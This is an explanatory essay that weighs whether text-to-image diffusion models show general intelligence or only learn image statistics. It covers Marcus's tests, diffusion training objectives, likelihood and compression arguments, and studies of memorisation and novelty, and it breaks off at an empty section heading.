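# Text-to-image diffusion models: general intelligence or narrow image statistics?

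## The question and how a text-to-image diffusion model works

A text-to-image diffusion model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many steps until a picture remains. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion introduced the technique to a wide audience in 2022. Users soon found that these models could draw scenes that had never been photographed, such as an astronaut riding a horse, and people have disagreed since about what that ability shows. Some take it as a sign of general intelligence, the ability to perform or learn a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others see a narrow system, competent at only one kind of task or output, that recombines the statistics of its training pictures.

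### Marcus's three questions

In *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether text-to-image systems can generate high-quality images, whether the images match the prompt, and whether the systems understand the world the images depict. He answered yes to the first question, saying that only highly trained human artists could do better. The record on the second was mixed, since the models drew an astronaut riding a horse well but a horse riding an astronaut badly.

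Marcus based his judgment on the third question. He argued that general intelligence needs knowledge that a system can reason with and act on. A system that only converts many sentences into pictures, and does so unreliably, might transform the practice of art without being a step towards general intelligence. Marcus was responding to enthusiasm like that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had greeted DALL-E 2 with the remark that "AGI is going to be wild" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Marcus also had reservations about the blogger Scott Alexander's argument, which he read as treating the apparent progress of image models as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

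The third question is awkward to test because nobody can say what the right picture of an impossible scene would look like, and a strange result may pass for surrealism. After a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, Marcus tried prompts about the parts of ordinary things and what those parts are for, where a picture can be plainly wrong. One was "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". Craiyon, a small free image generator, handled prompts of this kind badly, and Stable Diffusion did little better. When Marcus asked Stable Diffusion to sketch a person and colour purple "the parts that hold things", nine further attempts produced one marginal success. It had trouble even with a white bicycle with green wheels.

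These results are weaker evidence on the third question than they look. To label the rolling parts of a bicycle, a system has to parse a relative clause, identify the wheels and write legible letters, and the image models of 2022 could barely write. Failing at any of these spoils the picture. Marcus points out that the green wheels avoid both the difficult syntax and the question of function. But that failure may bear on the second question as much as the third. The tests also used only a handful of prompts, and the models are now four years old. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), a company announcement, reports significant gains over its earlier models in handling complex prompts and in accurate lettering in several languages. There is little left to argue about on the first question. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the company's newest model makes a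 one-megapixel picture in three seconds and a sixteen-megapixel one in under fifteen.

### The case for learning from pixels

Black Forest Labs also makes the most developed case for the other side. Researchers who had created Stable Diffusion founded the company, which is based in Germany. In November 2026, its co-founder Andreas Blattmann and his colleague Dustin Podell explained their views on the Latent Space podcast, in an episode titled "Building Visual Intelligence" (moon.fm, 2026). A summary of the episode, *Building Visual Intelligence* (2026), describes generative models trained on visual data as "a meaningful path toward general intelligence", though this is the wording of gen-ai.news, which published the summary. In a Stanford guest lecture in April 2026, which appeared as CS 153's *Frontier Systems* (2026), Blattmann himself said that learning from natural data will be "the fundament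 of all the kind of higher intelligence" in these systems.

Blattmann uses "natural data" to mean light and sound, which reach people without anyone having composed them. Text is different because humans created it and made it efficient, so each sign carries far more information than a pixel does. Children spend years watching, listening and handling things before they can read, and Blattmann thinks a three-year-old already has a kind of intelligence very different from a language model's. He therefore thinks that starting with language and adding the senses later is the wrong order.

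The next step in the argument is that a network trained to predict such data has to form internal representations tied to how the world works. Le Fil IA's *Construire l'intelligence visuelle* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the podcast, gives Blattmann's example: when a camera circles a person, a video model must eventually produce the back of the head. The summary adds that this is a much harder test than judging a single picture, but does not prove that the model understands physics. A network could draw a convincing back of the head because it understands solid bodies, or because its training videos contained many backs of heads.

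Blattmann does not make this claim for text-to-image models. In the CS 153 lecture he called Stable Diffusion "a unimodal model made for the purpose of content creation", meaning it handled a single kind of sensory data. He puts his hopes in training on pictures, video and sound together, because the sound of two objects colliding carries information that the sight of them lacks. He considers observation only the first stage. The second is interaction, in which the model controls a robot, for example, and is trained on the results.

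His company, Black Forest Labs, has gone further in print. *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026) describes a version of its FLUX 3 model that controls robots tested at the carmaker Audi, and concludes that a single model able both to make pictures and to control robots is "a model of how the world behaves". According to the same announcement, over 95% of the training compute went to video prediction. The company built the robot version with specialists in robot learning, who adapted the video-trained network to the job. The robots are therefore some evidence of what a network can learn from video, but rather little evidence of what it can learn from captioned still images.

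Marcus's and Blattmann's views are closer than their conclusions suggest, since neither thinks that drawing from captions is enough for general intelligence. They disagree about whether learning to generate visual data gives a network any usable knowledge of the world. Researchers can investigate this in image models, but they need some idea of what the parts of such a model do.

### From prompt to picture

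A text-to-image diffusion model first passes a prompt, such as "a red cube left of a blue sphere", to a text encoder, a language network that turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The original Stable Diffusion used an encoder called CLIP, which splits the prompt into word-sized pieces, pads the sequence to 77 places and outputs 768 numbers for each place. Each vector depends on the neighbouring words as well as its own, so the vector for "cube" can encode that the cube is red. The rest of the system never receives the words, so if the encoder blurs which colour goes with which shape, or which object is on the left, the later components cannot recover that information.

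A 512-by-512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, and training a generative model directly on so many takes a lot of computation. Most of these numbers are redundant because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other. Blattmann and his colleagues therefore first trained a compression network, which he likens in the CS 153 lecture to a learned version of JPEG. It keeps what matters to a human viewer and discards much of the rest. Stable Diffusion's compressed image is a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each point, or 16,384 numbers, a forty-eighth of the original. Generation starts by filling this grid with random numbers, called noise.

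Next comes the denoiser, the neural network that estimates the noise in a noisy image. It has learned from examples in which software mixed a compressed training picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a known proportion $t$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean picture, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, $t$ and the caption's vectors, and estimates the difference $v = \epsilon - x$, which points from the picture towards the noise. Training adjusts the denoiser to bring this estimate closer to the true value of $v$. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, simple algebra converts an estimate of $v$ into an estimate of the noise. This method is called flow matching, and *Out of the Black Forest*, an article on the company's FLUX.1 models, classes it as a form of diffusion. Stable Diffusion mixed picture and noise by a slightly different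 formula.

The system generates a picture by running this process backwards. With $N$ equal steps, each step subtracts $v/N$ from the current grid. Suppose one number in the starting noise is −1.2 and the denoiser's estimate implies a value of 0.8 there in the finished picture. Then $v$ is −2.0, and with four steps the first one moves the number to −0.7. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from the changed grid, and the process repeats until $t$ reaches zero.

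The repetition is necessary because the first estimate is bound to be vague. Pure noise contains no information about any particular picture, so the denoiser can at best start with an average of all the pictures that fit the prompt, something like a reddish smear on the left and a bluish one on the right. Blattmann makes a similar point that infinitely many images fit the description "a blue bird", with the bird on a branch or in flight. Each step moves the grid towards one arrangement, so the next estimate can be more definite. The broad layout settles before the texture. The starting noise determines which of the many possible cubes appears, and with the usual deterministic procedure the same noise and prompt give the same picture.

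At every step the prompt steers the result, which is what engineers call conditioning. Through a mechanism called attention, each point of the grid computes how much weight to give to each of the prompt's vectors. Where the cube is taking shape, the vectors for "red" and "cube" should weigh most. No rule enforces this. The denoiser has learned the association from captions, and it can go wrong and put blue on the cube. Developers usually also exaggerate the prompt's effect. They blank out some of the captions in training, so that the denoiser can make estimates with or without a prompt, and in generation they combine the two:

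$$v = v_{\text{blank}} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{blank}})$$

With a weight $w$ above 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely than it otherwise would, at some cost in variety.

Finally, the decoder, which is the second half of the compression network, expands the grid into pixels. It doesn't receive the prompt. It supplies fine detail, but the grid already determines whether the cube is on the left.

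The components learn from different material, and often different organisations train them. OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP's trained text encoder without changing it. The compression network learns from pictures alone, by compressing and reconstructing them. Only the denoiser learns to build pictures from descriptions. Stable Diffusion's denoiser was trained on a public collection of over two billion captioned web images and on subsets of it. Blattmann says FLUX.1 was trained in several stages, first on a large body of captioned pictures, then at higher resolutions, and then to suit what the company expected customers to want, along with distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what used to take many.

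This division of labour makes it harder to judge what "the model" has learned. A news item on pbnews (2026) describes image generators as typically dependent on external "teachers", frozen networks such as CLIP that supplied an understanding of meaning the generators could not acquire on their own. Blattmann similarly told the Stanford students that researchers had aligned the internal representations of image generators with those of separately trained vision networks, so that the generators would be more than "stupid pixel generators". His company's Self-Flow method, from March 2026, is an attempt to do without this outside help. But in many of the models that people have tested, a network that does not itself generate images is partly responsible for both correct and incorrect pictures.

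### New combinations and new values

The argument started because text-to-image models can draw things that no training picture showed. This ability comes in more than one kind. Suppose someone trains a small model on pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes, but leaves out three of the nine combinations.

| | cube | sphere | cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | in training | in training | left out |
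| blue | in training | left out | in training |
| green | left out | in training | in training |

The model was trained on images of blue cubes, blue cones, red spheres and green spheres, but no blue spheres. Every row and column has filled cells, so training included each colour and each shape, and only the pairing is new. If the model draws a blue sphere correctly on request, it shows compositional generalisation, which means correctly generating known concepts in combinations that were absent from training.

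Interpolation and extrapolation concern quantities. A model interpolates when it correctly generates a value between those it was trained on, such as a cube three centimetres wide after training on cubes of two and four centimetres. It extrapolates when it correctly generates a value outside the training range, such as a cube of eight centimetres, or nine cubes after training on at most seven. Drawing a yellow cube when no training picture contained yellow does not count as compositional generalisation, because one of the ingredients was missing from training.

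The boundaries depend somewhat on how we describe the data. Purple looks like a new concept if we list colours by name, but on a scale of hues it falls between red and blue. A blue sphere is a new combination if the training examples include blue objects and spheres but no blue spheres.

Compositional generalisation matters for image models because the number of possible scenes multiplies with each added element. Twenty colours and a thousand kinds of object make 20,000 coloured objects. Placing two of these side by side gives 400 million ordered pairs, and four spatial relations (left, right, above, below) bring the total to 1.6 billion scenes, before counting lighting, style or a third object. No collection of pictures covers all these combinations evenly, so a useful model must routinely produce ones missing from its training data. With a released model, though, it is hard to know which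 combinations were missing. Even an astronaut on a horse may appear somewhere among billions of web images, which include drawings and film posters. A strict test therefore needs a training set whose contents the experimenter controls.

### Three accounts of general intelligence

Whether filling every empty cell would bring a model closer to general intelligence depends on the definition, and the definitions in use have quite different requirements.

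Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Their formal version adds up the agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

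$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. An environment that takes ten bits to specify has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes twenty bits has a weight of about a millionth.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the weighting because an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, while almost all environments are more complex than that. It also notes that the score varies with the reference computer used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.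 *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that nobody can apply the measure directly to real agents.

A text-to-image model hardly fits this account. It returns one picture for each prompt, pursues no reward and carries nothing over from one request to the next. Someone could build a wrapper that turns observations into prompts and pictures into moves, but the wrapper would then account for much of the performance, and the model's fixed weights would not change after a win or a loss. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents the nearest real case, a network adapted from FLUX 3 through further training to predict a robot's next actions. That network fits the Legg–Hutter framework in a way that a plain image generator does not. Skill at new combinations of colour and shape would add very little to the sum.

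François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", judged relative to what was built into the system, how much experience it received and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill alone is little evidence of intelligence under this definition, because a system with unlimited training data can become highly skilled at any number of tasks with hardly any ability to generalise. An image model trained on two billion captioned pictures is close to the case Chollet had in mind, so its beautiful output shows very little about its intelligence. Its intelligence depends instead on how little further experience it needs to learn something else.

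Podell's early work on FLUX Kontext hints at an answer. According to Le Fil IA, Podell suspected that a model able to draw a dog wearing a hat already had information about where hats go. After a few hours of training on a small set of annotated photographs, the model could place a logo on a shirt, crudely, but well enough to justify months of further work. That is little training, but Chollet's standard also depends on how much the new task differs from what the model has already learned. The difference here was small, because the network had already learned from vast numbers of clothed figures. People also chose the examples and ran the training.

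Stronger evidence of this type exists for video. *Video models are in-context learners*, from Google DeepMind, reports that off-the-shelf video generators perform many visual and reasoning tasks better when the prompt contains worked examples, and that errors fall as the number of examples increases, with no change to the network's weights. To do well on Chollet's account, a still-image model would have to show something comparable on tasks remote from its training. A weakness of the account is its practical test, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that people find easy and that resist memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

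The third and least technical account is that a system is generally intelligent if it does a broad range of tasks about as well as people do. One informal definition collected in *Universal Intelligence* equates intelligence with "doing well at a broad range of tasks". Whether a system qualifies then depends on which tasks are listed and which people set the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

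For an image model, breadth would mean competence at tasks other than illustration. A model that produces only pictures can still do such tasks, because a picture can contain the answer to a problem, such as a route drawn through a maze, an outline around a tumour, or a page with a sum worked out on it. Many of these tasks need a model that accepts pictures as well as text, as FLUX Kontext does. Success at even a long list of them would establish breadth only within vision, and the human standard also covers conversation, argument and projects that last for months. This account is more forgiving than Marcus's in one respect, because a model that cannot find the wheels on a bicycle may make up for that failure on other tasks, whereas Marcus takes it as a reason to doubt everything else the model draws.

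## Whether "pixel likelihood" describes what these models learn

Some diffusion models learn, to a fair approximation, to assign high likelihood to the pixels of their training pictures, but this is a poor description of most of those in use. Likelihood here means the probability or density that a model gives to data. One argument for calling image generators narrow rests on this description of their training rather than on what they can draw. The reasoning is that someone who knows only which pixels are probable knows image statistics and nothing more general, so the model must be narrow too. That conclusion would not follow even if the description were exact.

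### From noise prediction to the score

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced the training loss that later image models use or adapt. With a caption added, it is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a training picture, $\epsilon$ is the random noise mixed into it, and $t$ sets the noise level. The mixture is $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise. In flow matching, these are $1-t$ and $t$. The caption's vectors are $c$, the denoiser's adjustable weights are $\theta$, and $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ is its estimate of the noise. The double bars mean that we square the error at every number in the picture and add up the squares, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, noise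 and noise levels. Flow-matching models estimate $v$ instead, which we can convert to a noise estimate with $\hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,\hat v$.

Nothing in the formula mentions probability. The connection runs through the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy pictures, which shows how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. Suppose the training set held a single picture $x$. Its noisy versions would form a bell curve around $\alpha_t x$ with spread $\sigma_t$, and the gradient of the log density at $x_t$ would be $-(x_t - \alpha_t x)/\sigma_t^2$, which equals $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$. In a real training set many pictures could lie behind the same noisy grid. The score is then the average of $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$ over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given the grid. The noise estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average with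 the same weights. So a well-trained denoiser also supplies the score:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c) \approx -\frac{\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\sigma_t}$$

If the noise estimate at one point of the grid is 0.8 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.5, the score there is −1.6. Lowering the value at that point by 0.01 therefore raises the log density by about 0.016.

### The likelihood bound and the weighting of noise levels

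The exact likelihood of a picture is expensive to compute, so researchers often work with the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that the common diffusion losses all have the form

$$L_w(x) = \frac{1}{2}\int w(\lambda)\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\theta \rVert^2\right] d\lambda$$

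where $\lambda = \log(\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2)$ measures how strong the picture is relative to the noise, and $w(\lambda)$ is the weight on errors at that level. If $w$ is 1 everywhere, minimising the loss is the same as maximising the ELBO. The losses that developers use have other weights. The table gives three cases, scaled so that each weight is 1 when picture and noise are equally strong. The middle column assumes the cosine schedule, a common rule for how often training visits each noise level.

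| Picture to noise | ELBO | Noise prediction, cosine schedule | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 0.22 | 9 |

Both practical losses give much less weight than the ELBO to nearly clean pictures, where only fine grain remains to be repaired. Coarser content settles at higher noise. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) estimated the noise level at which various details of a prompt are settled in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Global colour, such as blue walls, settled early in generation, while the noise was still heavy, and the presence of a cat or a window settled later. Changing the loss weights therefore also changes which features of a picture count most in training.

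Ho and colleagues compared training on the likelihood bound with training on a simpler loss, using CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square. The bound gave a code length of at most 3.70 bits per colour value, against at most 3.75 for the simpler loss, so it did slightly better on likelihood. But it produced far worse pictures, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, so lower is better.

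A modified form of likelihood still applies to some of these models. Kingma and Gao prove that if the loss's weight never falls as the noise increases, the loss is equivalent to the ELBO on training pictures with noise added to them. Flow matching meets this condition, but the usual noise-prediction loss does not, because its weight peaks at intermediate noise levels. On ImageNet photographs 64 pixels square, replacing the usual weights with ones that meet the condition improved FID from 1.85 to as low as 1.68, so good pictures do not require abandoning likelihood. "The likelihood of noisy pictures" is a defensible description of flow matching, and adding noise wipes out fine detail first.

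### Compressed grids, guidance and human preference

The word "pixel" is also a problem. Stable Diffusion's denoiser works on a compressed grid, so $x$ in the loss stands for that grid rather than the pixels. Kingma and Gao's analysis covers such models, but the likelihood is then that of the grid. Premkumar (2025), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, argues that compressed models work so well because the decoder handles the fine detail. This spares the denoiser an enormous amount of information, so it only has to produce the content of the picture.

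Guidance, the exaggeration of the prompt's effect, changes things again when the model generates. In terms of probability, a guidance weight $w$ steers each step towards

$$p(x_t \mid c)\; p(c \mid x_t)^{\,w-1}$$

The first factor is how probable the noisy picture is given the prompt, and the second is how strongly the picture suggests the prompt. A weight of 3 squares the second factor. Premkumar points out that the altered score does not correspond to any known process of adding noise, so the steps do not recover the distribution of the training pictures. In a test with two sets of correlated Gaussian variables, guidance strengthened the correlation but also changed the relationship between them. Guidance does not change the network's weights, but people who judge a model by its pictures are usually judging samples from this altered distribution.

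Developers may also tune a finished model on human preferences. In one common method, people choose the better of two pictures for the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the generator is trained further to produce pictures that this network scores highly. According to Blattmann, FLUX.1's training ended with stages that served a similar commercial purpose. A picture that people like is not necessarily a probable one. Language models have the same gap between their initial objective and their final behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a language model to write code or solve science problems.

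A typical text-to-image model therefore learns to denoise compressed images, given their captions, using a reweighted likelihood objective. Its developers then adjust both the network and the sampling to suit users. "Pixel likelihood" describes a model trained on raw pixels with the ELBO and sampled without guidance, but hardly anyone uses such a model to make pictures.

### What an objective leaves open

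A loss function scores a network's noise estimates but doesn't specify how the network arrives at them, so the objection that likelihood on compressed grids is just as superficial as likelihood on pixels doesn't establish that these models are narrow. Suppose a noisy picture shows a lamp in front of a mirror. One network might estimate the noise around the reflection from thousands of stored fragments of mirrors. Another might represent the lamp, the mirror and the rule that relates them. If their estimates are equally accurate, their losses are equal. The two networks would differ on an unusual arrangement of mirrors, and only a test could show which kind we have.

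The same inference has been unreliable for language models. Their basic objective is to predict the next word, which might suggest that they learn only which words tend to follow which. Yet *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the various methods of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to gauge the pace of progress by tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning accounts for some of what finished language models can do, but a predictive objective clearly does not confine a network to surface patterns.

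The parallel with language models shows that a predictive objective need not produce a narrow system, but I think it gives little reason to expect that an image objective will produce a general one. People write text to convey something, and a wrong guess at the next word is often a mistake of fact or logic, while a wrong guess at a pixel is usually a mistake about grain or shading.

### The argument from compression

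A bolder reply is that predicting data very well requires understanding it. This view rests on an exact equivalence between prediction and compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the equivalence through arithmetic coding, which gives short codes to probable data and long codes to improbable data. If a model assigns a picture the probability $p$, the compressed file takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a picture with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about ten bits. Any improvement in average log-likelihood therefore reduces the average file size by the same amount.

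The mirror shows why understanding might help. A compressor that can represent reflection encodes the lamp once, adds the mirror's position, and can derive most of the reflection from those, whereas one that cannot has to encode the lamp twice. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the paper and of the universal definition of intelligence, has long linked compression to intelligence, and since 2006 has sponsored a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. The theoretical ideal predictor combines every predictor a computer could run, weighting each by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. Legg and Hutter weight environments by the same rule. On any data, the ideal predictor's code is longer than that of any other predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. No computer can run the ideal predictor, but it makes precise the idea that the best compressor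 finds whatever structure there is.

Delétang and colleagues also tested real models, including Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. They cut ImageNet photographs into grey patches of 32 by 64 pixels, which Chinchilla compressed to 43.4% of their original size. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. Chinchilla also compressed recorded speech to 16.4% of its original size, compared with 30.3% for a specialised audio format. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia text roughly doubled the size of the image patches. Chinchilla had evidently learned to pick up patterns in unfamiliar data from the data itself.

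The comparison leaves out the size of the compressor. If one counts the parameters of Llama 2, a smaller language model in the same tests, the "compressed" gigabyte of patches takes up more than fourteen gigabytes. A more serious limitation for the question of understanding is that small grey patches consist mostly of smooth areas, edges and texture, which a network can predict well without representing the object they came from. The experiment is good evidence that predictive training can produce a broad ability, but it gives little reason to think that compressing pictures requires knowledge of what they show.

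### Where the bits go

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Storing them at an illustrative 3 bits each takes about 590,000 bits. Suppose the caption puts a red cube to the left of a blue sphere, and a model doesn't use the word "left" and gives half its probability to the opposite arrangement. The correct picture is then half as probable as it should be, so encoding it takes one more bit. If the same model predicts texture well enough to shorten the code by 1%, it saves about 5,900 bits. It then has a higher likelihood than a model without the texture gain that always puts the cube on the correct side, even though it puts the cube on the wrong side half the time.

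Measurements on real models look much the same. Ho and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model used 3.75 bits per value, of which 1.78 were enough to reproduce the picture with an average error of about one brightness level out of 255. The other 1.97 described differences too small to see. Premkumar estimated that between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the information in pixel-based diffusion models connects pictures with their class labels. The share is small partly because a label drawn from ten classes can carry at most 3.3 bits. A detailed caption carries more, but still very little compared with the pixels.

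*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes how a model can fail obviously and still have a high likelihood. If a model with excellent likelihood is changed to output white noise 99% of the time, every real picture is still at least a hundredth as probable as before, so the log-likelihood falls by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats (under seven bits). Even on pictures as small as CIFAR-10's, the difference between two models can be thousands of nats. Conversely, a model that stores its training pictures and adds imperceptible noise makes excellent pictures but assigns very low likelihood to new ones. The paper is not about texture or meaning, but the same arithmetic applies to any mistake that lowers the log-likelihood by only a few bits.

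High likelihood is not a sign of a good picture. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards the pictures they assign the highest density, and got cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood. On a set of face photographs, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, which PNG file size roughly measures. Ordinary sampling never produces these high-density pictures because detailed pictures vastly outnumber them.

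All of this is strong evidence against using likelihood to measure understanding in image models, but weaker evidence against the possibility that training on likelihood produces understanding. Much of the 590,000 bits is random grain that no model can learn to predict, and it adds the same amount to every model's loss. Once a network has learned the predictable part of texture, it can lower its loss further only by learning harder regularities, which include where objects go. The model also doesn't always have to learn the bit for left and right alongside texture. At high noise the texture has vanished and mainly layout and colour remain to be estimated, and flow matching gives extra weight to those noise levels. Premkumar found a similar separation in a model of handwritten digits. An encoder trained to assist the noisier stages produced codes that clustered by digit, but its codes for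 the nearly clean stages did not.

A small change in average loss can also accompany a large change in ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures for OpenAI's language models on a fixed sample of the company's code. From 2022 to early 2026, the logarithm of perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year, while the models went from GPT-3.5 to much more capable systems. It is unknown whether the last small reductions in an image model's loss accompany similarly large improvements in ability.

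Lossy compression, which may discard details viewers will not notice, is a fairer test of the compression view for pictures. *Compressed Image Generation with Denoising Diffusion Codebook Models* (Ohayon, Manor and colleagues, 2025) turned a diffusion model into a lossy compressor. At each denoising step, the method picks the noise from a short fixed list that best steers the result towards the target picture, and the compressed file records those choices. With 64 entries in the list and 1,000 steps, the file would take 6,000 bits. The method achieved state-of-the-art results for perceptual quality. Diffusion models evidently capture much of what makes a picture look right to people, though such a picture can still have the cube on the wrong side.

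The loss also cannot explain how these models generate anything new. A denoiser that minimised it perfectly on a finite training set would only reproduce the training pictures, so any new picture depends on how a real network falls short of that minimum.

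## Theories of how diffusion models make new images

A perfect denoiser can only copy because its training set is a finite list of pictures, $x_1$ to $x_n$. Adding noise turns each picture into a bell curve around $\alpha_t x_i$ with spread $\sigma_t$, so the density of noisy pictures is an average of $n$ bell curves. The exact score is the gradient of that average's logarithm:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,(\alpha_t x_i - x_t), \qquad W_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t - \alpha_t x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\lVert x_t - \alpha_t x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

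Each term pulls the noisy picture $x_t$ towards one training picture scaled down by $\alpha_t$. The weight $W_i$ is the probability that $x_t$ began as picture $i$, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose each picture is a single pixel, and the two training pictures have values of +1 and −1. The signal fraction $\alpha_t^2$, the picture's share of the mixture's variance, is 0.5, and the noisy pixel has a value of 0.3. The two bell curves centre on 0.71 and −0.71. The squared distances from 0.3 are 0.17 and 1.01, and $2\sigma_t^2$ is 1, so the weights are proportional to $e^{-0.17}$ and $e^{-1.01}$. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.70 for +1 and 0.30 for −1. The best estimate of the clean pixel is therefore $0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40$, a value that neither training picture has.

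The remaining steps turn the blend into a single training picture. A deterministic step to a signal fraction of 0.8 moves the pixel to 0.37. The bell curves are now narrower and further apart, so the weight on +1 rises to 0.96. At a signal fraction of 0.95, the pixel is at 0.67 and the weight on −1 is less than one in a billion. The last step ends at +1. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback. The closer a noisy picture comes to one training picture, the more weight that training picture gets, which moves the noisy picture closer still. The same thing happens with hundreds of thousands of pixels, so a model with the exact score can turn noise only into its training pictures.

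### How often trained models copy

Real models do copy training pictures, though rarely. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They found 109 near-copies. With Google's Imagen, a larger model, they found 23 from only 1,000 captions.

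Most of the pictures that Stable Diffusion copied appeared at least 100 times in its training set. The search targeted duplicates, so this partly reflects where the researchers looked. But they also tested the 10,000 most unusual pictures and found that Stable Diffusion copied none of them, while Imagen copied three of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data. They also generated about a million pictures from 16 small models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, and found copies of 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5% of the collection. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this search needed a known training set and several models trained on different parts of it.

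Stable Diffusion copied only 109 of the 350,000 training pictures it was most likely to copy, which is strong evidence that it is far from the exact score. But this rate is a lower bound on copying, because it counts only near-identical pictures. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found what he calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training picture but not all of it, including in newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

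In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why diffusion models usually don't copy their training images. They trained U-Nets, a common convolutional design for denoisers, on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The networks began to generate good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces they were trained on. Copying began after roughly 300 steps for each face in the training set, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and almost ten million for 32,768. Stopping training between those two points produces good pictures without copies, and the interval widens as the training set grows.

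Copying was still delayed in proportion to the number of faces when the researchers used every face in every training step, so seeing each face less often cannot be the only reason a larger set delays copying. They attribute the delay to the structure of the exact score, which has a smooth part that resembles the score for faces in general and a jagged part that depends on the particular faces in the set. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. If the training set is large enough for the network's size, the network cannot represent the jagged part, and copying never starts however long training lasts.

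This explains the absence of copies better than it explains the quality of the new images. A network can miss the exact score in countless ways, and most of them would produce rubbish. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) found that small changes to a U-Net led to very different kinds of new image, many of them highly unrealistic. It concludes that diffusion models succeed only when the biases of the network's design closely match the structure of the data.

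### Local scores and patch mosaics

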